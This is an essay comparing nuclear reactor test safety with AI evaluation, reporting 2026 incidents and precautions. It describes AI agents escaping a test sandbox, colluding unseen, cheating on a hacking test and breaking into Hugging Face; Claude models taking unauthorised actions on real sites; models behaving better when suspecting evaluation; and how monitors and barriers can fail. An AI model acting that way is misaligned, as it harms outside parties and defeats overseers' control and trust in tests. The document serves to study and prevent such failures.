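At s = 0.90 this is about 0.5 percent, at 0.95 it is 8 percent, and at 0.99 it is 61 percent. Evaluators who counted only completed tasks would see almost no successes and then a jump, so it helps to measure success on individual steps as well. The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that the model cannot correct a mistake, and neither assumption is quite true of real agents.

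Some processes, such as the steam explosion that destroyed the SPERT core, do not occur in milder tests, so measuring the steps would not reveal them. OpenAI saw something similar in 2026, when agents that were supposed to work separately began to share what they had found. According to the company, this gave them abilities well beyond those of any single agent. A trend fitted to agents working alone would not have included the effect of sharing.

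AI evaluators have one advantage over reactor engineers. Once training is finished, they can test the full-size model as many times as their budget allows, without having to extrapolate from a smaller one. But the test environment still differs from the real world, and that difference contributed to several of the accidents described below.

### Tests that affected outsiders

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that models under evaluation had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a test of hacking skill and were looking for its answers. OpenAI had left off the safeguards in its released products because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

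OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) gives a more detailed account, including warning signs that, in hindsight, should have prompted an earlier response. In late May, a team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an incident, dealt with the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the affected system. The evaluations then resumed, although the leaders of the response did not yet know that the agents had been working together. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days, and OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July.

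The design of the test made things worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may have had no solution. The 198 tasks made up 93 percent of those the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was nearly 50 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents rarely gave up, and the test did not reward them for stopping. Many had already found the answer by cheating and kept going only because they expected the scoring to be stricter than it was.

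Other cases came to light the same summer. They differ in how the model came to have a connection to the outside world.

| Test | Connection to the internet | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking evaluation | Blocked, but the models got round the block | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Four evaluations of Anthropic's Claude models | Open by mistake | Unauthorised access to outside systems |
| AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 | Open on purpose | Unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs |
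| Anthropic's other evaluations and internal use | Open for ordinary tasks | Unintended actions on real websites |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four evaluations in the second row, all built by the same outside partner. The instructions falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. The models tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real, and Anthropic also found them willing to take harmful actions to finish a task. The company's first search for such cases covered about 141,000 records of test runs and missed a January incident because it left out some runs that turned out to have internet access. A second search covered 481 million records and found no further case as serious.

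AISI's results come from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At the time, AISI routinely gave models internet access in its hacking tests, but it has since stopped. Its 9 runs in 43 are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 4 in 481 million, because most of Anthropic's records came from runs with no working connection and AISI was counting a broader class of actions. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of runs in which the model had both a connection and a reason to use it.

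The cases in the last row were much milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions on access to data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal, but the actions occurred during ordinary work rather than a hacking test. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

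OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July resembles mistakes made by reactor staff, most closely the Chernobyl crew's decision to carry on with an altered test. In both cases, the people who made the decision did not know what state their system was in.

The EBR-II team set the better example by installing a substitute trip before bypassing the usual ones. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on most of its internal coding agents, but did not run it on these evaluations. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. But it made that estimate afterwards, having improved the monitoring with this incident in mind. A tool adjusted to fit one event may still fail on the next one, as happened at LOFT.

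### Does the law cover testing?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act since 2 August 2026. It sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

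The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, which could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales, according to a Bloomberg account cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover the testing of unreleased models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the cases as a test of whether the Act applies when a model gets out of a test environment. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that it might, because the incidents could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

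An American bill contains a similar gap. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. It would also require them to report certain serious events, but only those "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The draft predates OpenAI's disclosure, so its sponsors may not have considered that a test could cause harm.

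Exempting research is reasonable while its effects stay in the laboratory, and strict rules might discourage companies from running safety tests at all. But testers are the people most likely to have switched off the protections. American nuclear law treats a test outside a power station's safety analysis as a reason for extra review rather than an exemption (10 CFR 50.59). An AI law could exempt routine experiments but still cover any test in which a powerful model runs without its usual safeguards.

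### Where the comparison breaks down

Wisakanto and colleagues want to use nuclear methods but acknowledge that some fit AI poorly. A fault tree works because a plant consists of pumps, valves and cables whose failure rates engineers can measure separately. Nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like that. Its inner workings emerge from training on enormous amounts of data, not from piece-by-piece design by developers, and researchers can explain only a little of them.

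MIRI, an institute that opposes building superhuman AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* by a former ExxonMobil reliability engineer. The essay argues that safety engineers usually have years of failure data and detailed models of cause and effect, whereas AI companies have benchmarks. It adds that mature industries do not begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety to the required level. The Atomic Energy Commission, however, licensed the first commercial nuclear plants despite large gaps in its knowledge.

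So the difference is partly one of degree. Reactor engineers knew the laws of conservation of mass and energy, but they had to fit many of their other formulas to experiments, and some of those formulas failed at full size. Reactors can also change, as Chernobyl's void coefficient did as the fuel burned up. But an AI model can change much faster, through further training or changes to the instructions and software around it. OpenAI found that one model's tendency to attack computer systems in the hacking test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT product's instructions and software.

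A reactor also does nothing to find the weak point in its containment. Standard risk calculations treat failures as random, but an AI agent may search for them. If each attempt to get past a barrier succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 10,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. If the agents share what they learn, they can all use a method that one of them discovers, so adding more barriers of the same kind may help little. Nuclear engineers have the same difficulty with common-cause failures, such as a fire that damages both sets of cables, but agents, unlike a fire, can deliberately search for a way past the remaining barriers.

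The hardest difference to deal with is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. Upstox quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned about whether it was being evaluated, and generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected that it was. Anthropic called this effect moderate and did not think the effect was hiding important problems, partly because it had also studied the model's internal workings and its behaviour in trial use.

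Instruments can disturb reactor tests, as the thermometers on LOFT's fuel rods may have done. Researchers could estimate that error by comparing rods with and without thermometers. Evaluators can try a similar comparison by making some AI tests look more realistic than others, but a model may still be able to distinguish even the realistic ones from normal use.

If a model behaves better in testing than in use, running more tests will not correct the estimate of how often it acts dangerously. By the rule of three, 3 million runs without a dangerous action would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 1 in a million, but only if the model behaves the same way in both settings. AI companies could manage that many runs, whereas reactor operators would need thousands of years.

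Training a model to pass a safety test can make its failures harder to detect. The MIRI essay uses the engineers' distinction between evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, and hidden ones, such as a flat spare. When a test catches a model deceiving its developers, the failure is evident. If the developers then simply train the model to pass that test, it may learn to deceive in ways the test does not detect, which would make the failure hidden.

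### Precautions that need less knowledge

Supporters of the comparison can accept most of these objections, because many precautions in reactor tests did not depend on understanding the reactor well. The BORAX-I team underestimated the energy of its final test, but a remote desert site and a favourable wind kept people safe. Planning a test, deciding when to stop it and keeping people away require much less knowledge than predicting its result.

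After the incidents, AI companies adopted several precautions of this kind.

| Reactor practice | AI counterpart in 2026 | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute trip at EBR-II | OpenAI requires monitoring of all tool-using evaluations of its strongest models | The monitor may not recognise a new kind of misbehaviour |
| Automatic scram | Anthropic's software blocks an escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person | It has to act before the model does |
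| Hold points during start-up | OpenAI is setting clearer rules on who may stop a run or approve its restart | Staff may restart without understanding the whole problem, as in July |
| Remote site and favourable wind for BORAX-I | Anthropic cut live web access in internal evaluations | Someone may set up the environment wrongly |

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the automatic stop in the second row. For OpenAI's most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rightly requires them to justify continuing rather than stopping. The crew at Chernobyl had no such rule and kept going because they saw no clear reason to stop. Half an hour may be too long for software that works faster than people, and OpenAI hopes eventually to make shutdown fully automatic in severe cases.

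Anthropic also paused some training and moved staff to security work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work.

Review before a test may require the fewest resources of these measures. *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the October findings, reports Anthropic's view that clearer written limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures. A reviewer could also have asked what the agents would do with tasks that nobody had solved. OpenAI now plans to reward models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping safely.

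These precautions still depend partly on knowledge. The Chernobyl staff didn't get enough review of their plan because they thought it was an electrical matter. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment and still missed the flaws that the models found. A desert gives some protection even against accidents nobody has imagined, but an isolated computer network protects only as well as its builders understand it. The reply therefore holds best for physical disconnection and the decision to stop, and less well for software barriers and monitors.

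Cutting the connection also makes the test less like real use. CSIS accepts this, arguing that safe tests cannot fully reproduce real systems and, after the recent containment failures, should not try. Anthropic points out that unclear instructions come up every day in real work, so its models have to handle them safely outside tests too. Developers could build imitation websites for the agents to use, but these might distort the test in a different way. In the four misconfigured evaluations, Claude had been told that everything around it was simulated, and it kept acting as if that were true when the systems were real.
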